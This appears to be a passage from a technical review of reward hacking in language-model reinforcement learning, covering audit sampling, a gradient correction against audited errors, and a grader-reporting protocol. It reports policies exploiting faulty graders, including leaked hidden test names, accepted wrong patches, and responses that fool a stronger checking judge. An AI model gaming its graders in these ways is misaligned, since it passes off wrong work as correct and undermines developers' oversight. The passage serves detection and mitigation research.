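Auditors can also group similar rollouts and read a few from each group. Moya and colleagues describe a method called Grift that groups responses by the changes they would make to the model's weights. Someone then inspects examples from each group and labels it. Suppose that 30 of 30,000 rewarded rollouts use the same trick. A random sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including one of them. If the 30 rollouts form one of 200 groups, reading two from each group also means reading 400 rollouts, but is certain to include the trick. However, the grouping may fail to separate these rollouts from the rest. In another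 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, showing a model ten rollouts at once made it better at detecting hacks, but it remained poor at detecting those that depended on the meaning of the code.

Weighting can still turn this targeted sample into an overall error rate, with each of the two rollouts from the small group counting as 15. Examples invented by an attacker can't be weighted this way because they weren't sampled from the policy. To estimate a rate for an error found that way, a developer has to count how often it occurs in the policy's own work. Rajan did something like this by writing new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks where models had submitted wrong patches, then running the tests on every passing patch for those tasks. The new tests rejected 31 of the 437 patches.

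The search has to continue as the policy changes. Zhang's check before training predicted where wrong programs would earn rewards, but only from mistakes that the policy already made. *Avalon-M1* describes audits of its environments before training and throughout the run, using the policy's own rollouts. These audits led to 305 merged fixes across 114 collections of environments. Some environments had leaked hidden test names or reference solutions to the policy. The number of fixes isn't an error rate, but it suggests how much an audit before training can miss.

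### Using audits to correct training

Developers usually respond to an audit by repairing the grader. Moya and colleagues propose using the audit to correct the training updates as well. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the chance of acceptance fastest, and h the direction that does the same for the wrong responses found by the audit. Ordinary training moves along g. The corrected update moves along

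g − λ × (h − the part of h that lies along g)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting only the part of h at right angles to g leaves acceptance rising at the same rate for the moment. If the grader accepts all correct work, as the proof assumes, every accepted response is either correct or a false positive, so any reduction in false positives is matched by an increase in correct responses.

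For example, suppose g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). Without a correction, the chance of acceptance grows at a rate of 1, with wrong responses contributing 0.6 and correct ones 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the contribution from wrong responses falls to 0.28. With λ = 1, it falls to −0.04, and the contribution from correct responses rises to 1.04. Accepted errors become less likely only if the correction outweighs the reward for them, and no fixed λ guarantees this throughout training.

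The team tested the method on the digit-replacement task described earlier, where only 2.2% of responses were correct after ordinary training. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when it covered a random quarter of them.

This is an impressive result for an easy case. The audit labels were perfect, and the team had taught the model the error before reinforcement learning began, so even a partial audit found plenty of examples. Auditing a quarter of the rewards in a frontier run would be extremely expensive, and a smaller audit might never include a rare error, leaving it with nothing to correct. Gupta and Joshi report a less favourable result from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, which alternated between the faulty grader and a perfect one. With the perfect grader used every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued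 were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and the policy still produced the trigger.

### What developers should report

Results from different training runs are hard to compare, because researchers rarely describe their graders in enough detail. In October 2026 Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol, whose main items are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
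| Grader | Its version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Grading errors | Both error rates (or J) and their uncertainty, measured on the policy's own responses when training begins and again when it finishes; whether the errors are random or systematic; adversarial probes of any model judge |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; variation between runs |
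| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparison runs with random rewards; tests published after the model's training data |
| Data | Audited reference answers; the grader's verdicts and the code |

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A higher test score is therefore weak evidence that the grader was right. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raised the score.

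The trusted reward needs careful reading too. When both rewards are 0 or 1,

average training reward − average trusted reward = (wrong rewards − wrong refusals) / rollouts

In the easy batch from the first section, the checker wrongly rewarded 8 answers in 1,000 and wrongly refused 60, so the training reward would be 5.2 points below the trusted one. If the policy learned a trick that earned 52 more undeserved rewards, the gap would close and the checker would look perfect. Reporting both error rates, as the protocol specifies, prevents this mistake. The trusted grader can also be wrong in ways that the policy learns to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained with reasoning judges and produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them.

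Measuring only at the start and end of training would not show when an error took hold, so the protocol could ask developers who may need to return to an earlier checkpoint to measure at several points in between. It could also ask for adversarial probes of test suites, not only of model judges, because attacks on test suites often succeed too. For those attacks, Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the runs.
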